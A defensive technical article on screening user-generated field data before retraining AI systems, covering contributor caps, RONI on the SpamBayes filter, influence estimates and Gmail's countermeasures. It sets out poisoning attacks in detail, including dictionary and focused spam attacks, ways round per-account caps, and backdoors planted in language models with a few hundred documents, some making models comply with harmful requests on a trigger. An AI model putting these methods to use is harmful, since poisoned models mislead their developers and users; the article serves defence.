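# Checks on field data before it is used to retrain an AI system

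## How field data reaches the next training run, and where it can be stopped

Field data, also called operational data, is the data that an AI system and its users produce once the system is in service, such as spam reports, star ratings, chat logs, sensor records and files that customers send in for analysis. Developers use it because conditions change after the first training run. Spammers find new wording and products change their names, so a model trained on last year's examples slowly gets worse. Retraining is any update of the model's parameters after the first run, whether an occasional full run or a small update every few hours.

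Anyone who can use a system that retrains on field data can also write part of its next training set. Supplying training data in order to make the resulting model misbehave is called poisoning. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) described filters that retrain periodically on new data, some of it under an attacker's control. It modelled this as a game in which the defender picks a training procedure, then the attacker picks data to exploit it.

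Developers respond with gates, which are checks that data, or the model trained on it, must pass before going further. Six kinds are common. Trust weighting admits or weights data according to the record of its contributor (the account, device, customer or feed that supplied it). A contributor cap limits how much one contributor can supply. An anomaly filter is a rule or model that rejects data unlike what the developer expects. Delayed inclusion holds data for a set time before training, so that attacks can be discovered first. Holdout replay scores the retrained model on trusted examples that the developer kept out of training. The sixth kind is human review.

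### One user report, from click to release

Take a mail service whose spam filter learns from its users. Someone finds a message in the spam folder and presses "not spam".

When the service collects a report, it records the message, the verdict, the account and the time. Collection is the natural stage to cap the number of reports per contributor, because reports are easy to count by account at this point. Both the cap and trust weighting depend on the account's identity, so a service that removes it from reports early can use neither.

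Each input is then labelled with the answer the model should learn for it. The arrangement that takes the least work uses the user's click as the label, and nobody checks it. Otherwise an employee or a second model decides whether the message really was spam. This is the first point at which a person may review the data. Barreno and colleagues point out that with careful hand labelling, an attacker can control the message but not its label.

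The labelled report then goes into storage, ideally into quarantine, a separate store where new data waits until it passes or fails the gates. The anomaly filter runs here. The wait, called delayed inclusion, gives the developer time to learn more, for instance that the account that sent the report was one of a thousand that appeared on the same afternoon.

During batch selection, the developer takes reports from storage, mixes them with older data and decides how much each should count. Trust weighting happens at this stage, so a report from an account with a good record counts more than one from a new account. The developer can also compare the whole batch with last week's to find anomalies that may not show in any single report, such as a fiftyfold jump in "not spam" reports about one sender.

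All six gates are outside the training run, but the developer can choose learning methods that limit the influence of a few deviant examples. Barreno and colleagues refer to robust statistics, which measures such methods by their breakdown point, the level of contamination at which an attacker can change the result by any amount. They also warn that methods built for the worst case generally do somewhat worse on average.

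Training produces a candidate model, which the developer tests with holdout replay, a golden set and a shadow run. A golden set is a curated collection of trusted examples that every candidate must handle correctly before launch. In a shadow run, the candidate processes live traffic without acting on its outputs, so that the developer can compare it with the current model. In another human review, a person reads the results and approves or stops the launch. Once released, the new filter determines which messages the next users see in which folder, and so what they can report.

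Each of these gates checks something different and misses the rest. An anomaly filter, or a reviewer reading one report, checks a single item, so poison that looks ordinary gets through. Caps and trust weighting apply to contributors regardless of what they wrote. Batch comparisons can reveal a coordinated campaign but are poor at detecting a few hundred items among millions. Tests on the candidate check its behaviour directly, whatever route the poison took, but only the behaviour that the test inputs provoke. Rejecting a candidate also wastes a training run and leaves the developer to work out which data caused the problem, whereas rejecting a report loses only that report.

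### What outsiders and insiders control

An outsider can write any message, and so has complete control over inputs. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, following the usual practice in computer security of overestimating the opponent. Whether an outsider also controls the labels depends on the system's design. In the mail example, an outsider with two accounts can send spam from one and mark it as not spam in the other, choosing both the input and the label. Users of a chat assistant can similarly write a prompt and rate the response, so they can try to poison the assistant through its feedback buttons.

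Poisoned data must also arrive in time for the relevant training run, or it is useless for that attack. The number of accounts matters too. If each account can contribute at most five reports, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned reports needs 50 accounts, so the cap adds roughly the price of 50 accounts to the attacker's costs. Spammers relied on volume when they attacked Gmail by reporting spam in bulk as legitimate.

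An insider, such as an annotator, a contractor or an engineer, can do more with less effort. Depending on the job, this person can write labels directly, place data in storage behind the quarantine, raise an account's trust score, loosen a filter's threshold or delete an inconvenient test case from the golden set. Checks on incoming data don't prevent any of this. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* lists record-keeping and limits on who may modify training data as remedies. It also helps if the person who can change the data cannot approve the model.

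### Three things an attacker might want

Some attackers want to make the model worse in general. A spammer, for example, might teach a filter to block so much normal mail that users switch it off, which lets the spam through. This kind of attack has to be noticeable in ordinary use, because its aim is to disrupt that use.

Other attackers want one particular output. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages with the same words in a different order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart. If it learns to accept the harmless version, it also accepts the pitch, and it classifies other mail almost as before.

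A backdoor is behaviour that poisoning plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase or a mark in the corner of an image. In the image-classification experiments of *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), giving training images wrong labels visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. The backdoors worked on 97 to 100% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images mostly stayed close to the baseline. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the largest loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor was 3.3 percentage points, in a simple linear model with a fifth of its training data poisoned. The models were small and the share of poisoned data was large, so these rates will not carry over to a large service, but the contrast between the two attacks probably will. Holdout replay on ordinary examples catches a general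 loss of accuracy well. It catches an attack on one chosen output only if the trusted examples include something similar, and it misses a backdoor unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

### Four measures, and what a catch rate leaves out

Gates can be compared on four quantities. The share of poison admitted is the fraction of the attacker's examples that get past the gate into training, and a filter's catch rate is the fraction it stops. Clean-data loss is the share of legitimate data that the gate wrongly rejects. Damage is how much worse the retrained model is than the same model trained without the poison. The measure of damage depends on the attack. It is accuracy for a general attack, error on the chosen input for a targeted attack, and attack success rate for a backdoor, meaning how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour. Delay is the time a gate adds between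 collecting data and releasing a model trained on it.

Vendors and papers tend to lead with the catch rate, which can vary widely with the type of attack and the mix of classes in the data. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned training images, compares filters, including one that caught 93.1% of the poison from one attack and 12.1% from another, while discarding 5.6% and 8.5% of the clean data, respectively. Another filter, SCALE-UP, caught all the poison from the first of those attacks when the classes were evenly balanced, but discarded 19.3% of the clean data. Field data is rarely balanced, and at the most uneven class mix SCALE-UP caught 67.3% of the poison and discarded 54.1% of the clean data.

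Even at its best, the filter rejects far more honest reports than poisoned ones when few reports are poisoned. Suppose a batch holds ten million reports, 250 of them poisoned. If the filter catches 93.1% of the poisoned reports and wrongly rejects 5.6% of the honest ones, it rejects about 233 poisoned reports and 560,000 honest ones. A human reviewer checking the rejects would read about 2,400 honest reports for every poisoned one.

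The larger difficulty is that blocking some of the poisoned data does not reduce the damage proportionally. How much the damage falls depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples.

### Poison count and poison share

Poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and poison share is the fraction that are poisoned. For a long time researchers reasoned mostly in shares. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that an attacker who controls a share s of the training examples can in general stop a learner from getting its error rate down to ε if s ≥ ε/(1 + ε). To keep a model from reaching 1% error, an attacker would need to control about 1% of the data, or about 100,000 of ten million reports. On this view, collecting more reports protects the developer, since a fixed number of bad reports becomes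 a smaller share.

For backdoors, that comfort looks mistaken. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and ran every combination three times.

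A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a clear success. With 100 documents the attack did not succeed. With 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

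The same team found the pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which is closer to what most retraining involves. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. To those results they fitted the curve

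success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

where n is the size of the dataset and p the poison count. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the outer exponent by a tenth, and a number raised to a power near zero is close to one. On this curve, a hundred times more data costs the attacker about five more examples. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well, so it is the flatness of the relationship that deserves belief, more than the formula.

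A filter's catch rate therefore means little unless you know how many poisoned documents reach the filter. The table applies hypothetical catch rates to the document counts that Souly and colleagues tested in their 72 models.

| Poisoned documents sent in | Catch rate | Documents admitted | Did a backdoor form at that count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 500 | Yes |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | Yes |
| 500 | 80% | 100 | No |
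| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | No |
| 2,500 | 90% | 250 | Yes |
| 25,000 | 99% | 250 | Yes |

A filter that catches half of 500 poisoned documents still lets through enough to leave the backdoor in place. Whether a 90% filter stops the attack depends on how many documents the attacker sends, and even a 99% filter fails if the attacker sends enough. To admit no more than 100 of N poisoned documents, a filter has to catch a share of at least 1 − 100/N. The best reason to use a contributor cap alongside a filter is that the cap limits N. The table makes filters look more effective than they would be in practice because it assumes a constant catch rate, while a real attacker would notice which documents got through and send more like those.

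Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. It says an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any data into the training set, and the exact number of documents mattered less. That is a fair point about text on the open web, but it is much weaker for a system that retrains on user reports, because an attacker can submit data by pressing a button on the screen.

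The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. Producing gibberish in response to a trigger is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest in use. Larger models may not be much safer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covers 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of harmful data faster than the smaller ones did. More complicated backdoors seem to need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that operates software tools to take a hidden extra action. The number of poisoned examples again mattered rather than their share of the data, but the backdoor did not work with fewer than 750. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*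 (2026), the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together, and even 10,000 examples were often not enough once the set had nine or ten phrases. The threshold therefore depends on the behaviour and the trigger, and it also depends on training settings. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

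Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and some of their results suggest that simple backdoors may not. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor sharply, though not to zero. Clean data without corrections worked more slowly. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. This is modestly good news for a system that retrains often, because the honest data that keeps arriving weakens old poison. But an attacker who still has an account can keep sending more poisoned data, and ordinary tests will not reveal this. On eight standard benchmarks, one of the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of a matching clean model.

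## SpamBayes: testing each message's effect before training on it

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tried a direct form of holdout replay on SpamBayes, a free mail filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they first worked out how to ruin the filter by sending it mail. They then tested each new message by training a small copy of the filter with and without it. The test stopped one of their two attacks completely but had little effect on the other.

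### How the filter scores words

SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, ham (legitimate mail) and unsure. It learns by counting words in labelled messages, and gives each word w a score:

score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word w. A word's score ranges from 0, if it appears only in ham, to 1, if it appears only in spam. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, so that a single occurrence has little effect. To score a new message, it combines the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels a message ham if the score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

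Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and "invoice" appears in 100 of the ham and 10 of the spam. Leaving aside the adjustment for rare words, its score is 0.09, which is good evidence of ham. If the filter then trains on 101 more spam messages that all contain "invoice", the score rises to 0.52 and the filter ignores the word. If those messages also all contain a rarer word, previously found in 20 ham messages and one spam message, that word's score rises from 0.05 to 0.83, and it now counts as evidence of spam in any message that contains it.

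An attacker can easily get those 101 messages into the training set. Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. If it trains on all incoming mail, the attacker only has to send the messages. Careful labelling by hand doesn't help, because the messages are spam and the attacker wants them labelled as spam. Even an organisation that trains only on the filter's mistakes may be exposed, since an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

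### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Adding words to an attack message does not weaken its effect on the words already there, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include every word the victim's correspondents might use. The Berkeley group approximated this with a 98,568-word English dictionary. They also used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion forums. This list added slang and common misspellings.

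The experiments used mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages, 52,790 of them spam, built around the mail of the energy company Enron. Adding 101 attack messages (1%) containing the Usenet word list to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would switch it off.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size, because the 204 messages in the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. A limit on message length would have caught this version. An attacker could avoid the limit by splitting the word list across shorter messages, but would have to send far more of them.

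The focused attack targets one legitimate message that the victim has yet to receive. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered out could send the victim spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. The experiment used 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets and a training set of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages (the paper gives this as 16% of the training set, but it is 6%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

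Both attacks make the filter block good mail. *Misleading Learners*, a later chapter from the same project, added a third attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The group called its main defence Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each candidate message, the procedure is:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail that the organisation already holds.
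2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many validation messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this five times with fresh draws and average the difference.
5. Reject the candidate if the average harm exceeds a threshold.

The training set is tiny so that one message can make a visible difference. In a set of ten ham and ten spam messages, one dictionary message raises the score of a word seen once in ham from 0 to 0.48. In the 10,000-message set above, one such message would raise the score of "invoice" only from 0.091 to 0.099.

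The figures in this example are invented but in the range the group observed. Each validation set has 25 ham messages, and the columns show how many of them the filter recognises.

| Draw | Without the candidate | With a dictionary message | With ordinary spam | With a focused message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 14 | 21 | 22 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 23 | 14 | 22 | 22 |
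| 5 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Average loss | | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 5.5, the organisation rejects the dictionary message and trains on the other two.

In the real test, every dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures rejected all the attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary ones. The sample is small, and the gap is not wide. The procedure also assumes that the mail it draws from is clean.

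A larger test by the Berkeley group in 2010 gave a better idea of RONI's drawbacks. It used training sets of about 1,000 messages, and set the threshold by measuring how much ordinary messages shifted the filter's accuracy. RONI again rejected every dictionary message. When Usenet dictionary messages made up 1% of the training set, the unprotected filter recognised 47% of ham and the protected one 95%. RONI also rejected 2.8% of clean ham and 3.1% of clean spam. Without any attack, it lowered the share of ham that the filter recognised from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. The group also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, since they look unlike anything in the validation set, but did not measure this.

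When the 2008 paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list, one member suggested building RONI into the filter to stop the untargeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he already did something like it intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

### Why the focused attack leaves no mark

RONI measures how much training on a message harms the filter's classification of the mail in the validation set. A focused attack message raises the spam scores of a rival bidder's name and a few other words. If no old message contains those words, the filter classifies the old mail almost exactly as before. The damage appears only when the bid arrives, after the filter has trained on the attack.

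In the 2010 test, RONI removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and only 25% when the attacker knew every word. The rate probably rose because the attack shared more words with ordinary mail. When the attacker guessed half the words, the target message reached the inbox 5.8% of the time without RONI and 19% of the time with it.

The organisation could add mock bids to the validation mail, but like golden sets for whole models, these would help only against attacks that somebody had thought of.

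### Moving the thresholds instead

The 2008 study also tried a defence that rejects nothing. An attack that raises the scores of ham tends to raise the scores of spam too, so the messages may stay in roughly the right order, and new thresholds might still separate them. The group trained the filter on half of the mail and scored the other half. For each possible cut-off t, they then computed

g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

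which is the share of all mistakes at that cut-off that would be missed spam. They put the lower threshold where g was 5% and the upper one where it was 95%, and also tried 10% and 90%.

Under the dictionary attack, the filter then never put ham in the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages were 1% of the training set. A user who has to look through the unsure folder gains little from such a filter, so the paper's conclusion is generous in calling this a successful defence.

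### One retraining per item

SpamBayes trains by counting words, so each small trial takes little compute. Even so, RONI made training about a hundred times slower in 2010, with unoptimised code. Retraining a neural network takes far more compute. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) measured about 18 minutes to fully retrain a model that summarises text. At that speed, testing 10,000 items one at a time would take about 125 days.

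Testing items in groups can save time. A developer could test 1,024 items together and, if the group fails, keep splitting the failing part in half and testing both halves. Finding one bad item would then take 21 retrainings instead of 1,024. But the 1,023 good items may improve the model enough to hide the harm from the bad one. Smaller groups reduce this risk but save less time.

Messages that each pass the test alone can still do harm together. An attacker could cut each 90,000-word message into ten messages of 9,000 words. By the filter's formula, the ten parts together would raise the word scores about as much as the original. If training on the whole message makes the filter misclassify seven more ham messages, training on each part should add only about one, fewer than some ordinary spam does. The attacker would need to send ten times as many messages, which a cap on messages per contributor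 might catch.

This problem is worse with backdoors. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor but 100 did not. A developer who tested those documents one at a time, or in groups of 100 each added only to clean data, would see nothing wrong, even if they knew the trigger. Testing each group together with all the data already admitted would catch the group that completes the backdoor, but the earlier groups would still be in the training set.

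### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence estimate predicts how a model would change if an item were missing from its training data, with no retraining. The standard version comes from robust statistics in the 1970s:

change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹ × g

The gradient of the model's error on the item, g, gives the direction in which the item pulls the parameters. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. The developer computes H only once, and then one gradient for each item. The estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so many small harms can add up to a visible one.

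The standard estimate is often too small because H still includes the item being removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, corrected this by recomputing H without the item. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, this means dividing the estimate by 1 − h, where h runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model's fit to an item depends largely on that item. An item with h = 0.5 has twice the effect that the standard formula gives. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from several classifiers, including a spam filter trained on 4,137 Enron messages, and refitted each one to find the true effect. The corrected estimate was close to the true effect in nearly every case, while the standard one was usually too small.

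In an idealised setting, the correction is guaranteed to give a good estimate only for groups much smaller than n/√d, where n is the number of items and d the number of parameters. For a dataset the size of the Enron one, n/√d is about 70 messages. The researchers don't expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

Neural networks add another difficulty, because two training runs on the same data give different models. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found in *f-INE* that several older methods of estimating influence gave the same image a high score when the model saw it early in training and a much lower one when it saw it later. Their method measures how strongly batches with and without the item push the model towards a chosen test answer, at many points in a single training run. The easier it is to tell the two sets of measurements apart, the greater the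 item's influence.

They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, adding 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning set. Over 60% of the slanted instructions landed in the top fifth of their ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method called LESS and an expected 20% for a random order. This is an improvement, but a developer who threw out the top fifth would lose almost a fifth of the clean data and still train on up to 20 of the 50 slanted instructions.

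Thota and Nilizadeh got better results by adding another check. They scored every training item by its influence on 1,000 clean documents, then ran the most influential fifth through classifiers that looked for reversed sentiment, toxic language, wrong facts or bias. Scoring the whole dataset took 14 minutes, less than one full retraining. With 10% of the data poisoned, they report catching 90.4% of the poison, or 73.8% when the attacker mixed items of high, medium and low influence. These rates probably count only the poison in the top fifth, since only 71 to 86% of all the poison was there. The missed poison may matter less, because low-influence items have little effect on the model. After they reversed the effect of the items they caught, the model recovered almost as well from the mixed attack (89.2%) as from the ordinary one (90.5%).

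Larger models need further approximations because inverting H becomes impractical. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes an approximation that works on models with billions of parameters, and uses it to find training text that makes a model toxic. It then penalises the influence of that text during training.

Each of these scores depends on what the developer chooses to measure influence on. Panda and colleagues used ten questions about Biden, the subject they had poisoned. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested a photo of a car labelled "truck" and measured its effect on how the model classified that same photo. The 1,000 clean documents Thota and Nilizadeh used are closer to what a developer would have, but the poison they tested had no trigger and altered summaries of ordinary text, so ordinary text was enough to reveal it. A message aimed at one future bid would probably score close to zero under all three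 methods, unless the developer already had similar mail to test on.

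## Gmail: limits on each contributor and tests before launch

Gmail, Google's mail service, has faced real attacks, whereas those on SpamBayes took place in a laboratory. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of his work on Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

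A spammer with enough accounts could use false "not spam" clicks to try to improve a sending server's reputation right away and to change the next version of Gmail's filter. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained in *The War Against Spam*, an earlier paper from Google, that Gmail counted the spam and legitimate mail from each sending address and domain. Users' clicks fed these counts, and mail from senders with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder. The clicks also supplied labels from which the filter learned its rules.

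Bursztein does not say how many false reports arrived, whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through, or how much each countermeasure reduced the damage. Outsiders cannot easily work out these effects, because Gmail combined a reputation system, a linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other techniques that he kept secret. An attack that skewed one of them might have done no harm overall. His advice comes from long practice, but he gives no measurements that others can check.

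He recommends that the developer limit how much of the training data a small group can supply, compare each new classifier with the previous one, and launch the new one only if it passes a test on a golden set.

### Capping what one account can supply

Bursztein suggests capping how much each account can contribute, or giving an account's reports less weight as it sends more of them. He would apply the same limits to internet addresses, and he warns developers not to give too much weight to the mistakes that users report.

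Suppose a million honest users send one report each, and an attacker with 1,000 accounts sends 100 from each. Without a limit, the attacker supplies 100,000 of 1,100,000 reports, or 9.1%. With a cap of three reports per account, the attacker supplies 3,000 of 1,003,000, or 0.3%. The cap removes no honest reports here, since each honest user sent only one.

A decaying weight counts every report from an account but gives later ones less weight. If the kth report has a weight of 1/k, then 100 reports have a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19. If each report instead has half the weight of the one before, the total stays below 2 however many the account sends.

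| Rule | Total weight of one attack account | Attacker's share | Accounts needed to get back to 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 9.1% | 1,000 |
| Cap of three | 3 | 0.30% | about 33,300 |
| kth report weighs 1/k | 5.19 | 0.52% | about 19,300 |
| Each report weighs half the last | 2 | 0.20% | 50,000 |

The gentler 1/k decay gives the most weight to an attacker's reports, but also to those of an honest user who reports often. Twenty reports from such a user have a total weight of 3.6 under the 1/k rule, 3 under the cap and 2 under the halving rule.

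The share of poisoned reports matters most for a bulk campaign like those against Gmail. A backdoor may depend on their number instead, and 3,000 still remain under the cap. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents, a twelfth as many, although a spam filter is a different kind of model. A decaying weight may work better than a cap against a backdoor, because a report with a small weight changes the model less, much as a lower learning rate does. A lower rate made one of their backdoors harder to plant, but they did not test weighted examples.

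The period the cap covers also matters. If each account may send three reports a week and the service trains on a year of data, the same 1,000 accounts can place 156,000 reports in the training set. That is 52 times as many as in one week, though their share stays at 0.3% if honest users keep reporting at the same rate. Capping each account's total reports in the training set avoids this increase.

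The example also favors the defender by assuming a million honest reports, because people rarely look in their spam folders to rescue good mail. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied a sample of reports from a large mail provider that held about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. If the attacker's 3,000 capped reports arrived on one such day, they would make up 9.1% of the 33,000 "not spam" reports, the same share as before. A developer should therefore work out the attacker's possible share separately for each kind of report.

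A cap on each contributor probably discards little honest data. When Zheleva and colleagues followed 2,715 reliable reporters for a month, few reported every day or nearly every day.

### Buying accounts

An attacker can respond to a cap by getting more accounts, so the cap deters large attacks much more than small ones. If accounts cost ten cents each, getting back to a 9.1% share in the invented case, under the cap of three, would cost about $3,300. An attack that needs only 250 reports would take 84 accounts and cost $8.40.

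The ten-cent price is invented, and Bursztein doesn't give one. He does say that limits on accounts and internet addresses are a major reason for the busy black-market forums that sell both. He was writing about limits on how often attackers can test a filter, but a cap on training data creates the same demand.

Services use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to make accounts harder to open. Taylor and colleagues wrote that spammers' programs still opened thousands of accounts, because the spammers passed the puzzles on to people. Some of these people were paid, and others did not know whom they were helping.

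In a lawsuit over Hotmail, then its mail service, Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). The complaint also involved DeCaptcher.com, a CAPTCHA-solving service, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*. The defendants allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of junk folders, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. Spread over even two million accounts, that is one report per account every ten days, so a cap of three reports a day, or even three a month, would barely have affected it.

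Microsoft also alleged that an associate of the main defendant then contacted the company and pointed to the statistics, which showed users moving the messages into their inboxes. Microsoft accepted this and unblocked the mail. If the complaint is accurate, a person reviewed the case and wrongly lifted the block because the evidence came from the attacker.

Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found bots casting "not spam" votes from compromised accounts. By looking for groups of accounts instead of judging each one alone, they identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. This method is more likely than a cap to catch a campaign in which each account casts few votes. If the false positive rate applies to honest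 accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly flag 170,000.

A cap on each contributor does not stop a crowd of people who each contribute once from their own accounts. Bursztein describes how 4chan users tried to lower the rating of CNN's app in 2017 by leaving thousands of one-star reviews. In such cases, he advises services to assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before imposing a penalty.

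### The influence limiter

A flat cap gives a new account the same allowance as one with years of good reports. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, summarises an alternative they published in 2007 that bases a contributor's influence on their record. They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much someone will like a film or an article.

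Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each one changes the system's prediction of how a particular user, called the target, will rate it. When the target rates the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating improved or worsened the prediction. A rater's credit is the sum of these gains and losses, plus a starting allowance of c/n. The algorithm limits the effect of the rater's next rating so that the harm cannot exceed this credit, even if the rating is as wrong as possible.

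It follows that each rater can do at most c/n of net harm, and n fake accounts together can do at most c, summed over all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The guarantee requires some mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

The limit also reduces the influence of honest newcomers at first. Suppose the largest possible error on one item is 1, and the developer will tolerate total harm of 1 from 1,000 fake accounts. Each new rater then starts with a credit of 0.001, so their first rating has about a thousandth of its normal effect. A perfectly helpful rating can at most double the credit, because a rater can gain no more than was at stake. Even an ideal newcomer therefore needs ten ratings to reach full influence, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and would need twenty if the developer wanted the same protection against a million fake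 accounts.

In general, the amount of information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows with log(n/c). In the example, guarding against a thousand times more accounts only doubles the amount discarded from a newcomer. Resnick and Sami proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of the same order. Until many ratings have come in, no algorithm can reliably distinguish an informed rater from a random guesser. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system can withstand the attack only by ignoring all raters.

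This method works poorly for mail reports. In the invented case, each honest user sends one report, so the limiter would reduce almost all the honest data to a thousandth of its normal effect. The service would also need a trusted verdict on each message to settle the credits. The guarantee covers only the immediate change in a prediction, while poisoned training data causes harm through later predictions. Resnick and Sami list that as an open problem.

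The bound also applies to net harm, so an account can offset a wrong report about one important message with correct reports on a thousand unimportant ones.

In another scheme, Zheleva and colleagues scored reporters on their past behaviour. In a simulation, the settings that kept every malicious account out of the trusted group also excluded 17% to 22% of honest users. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol in which each user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users. But the protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, so the total can still grow as an attacker adds accounts.

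### Comparing the new filter with the old one

Bursztein's second countermeasure is to compare the new classifier with the old one after training. In a shadow run, which he calls a dark launch, the new classifier runs alongside the old one without affecting users. In an A/B test, it filters a fraction of live traffic, so the developer also learns how users respond, but some of them are exposed to a filter that may be poisoned. A backtest runs the new classifier on past traffic. This needs the fewest resources, and the developer may already know the right answers, but old mail contains no new kinds of spam.

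Suppose a shadow run covers ten million messages, and the new filter delivers 40,000 that the old one blocked. This 0.4% change could be an improvement. But if 35,000 of those messages come from one group of senders, and thousands of recent "not spam" reports concern the same group, the developer has good reason to stop the launch. The developer would miss this pattern by looking only at the total. Someone also has to decide which filter is right, since retraining is supposed to change some verdicts.

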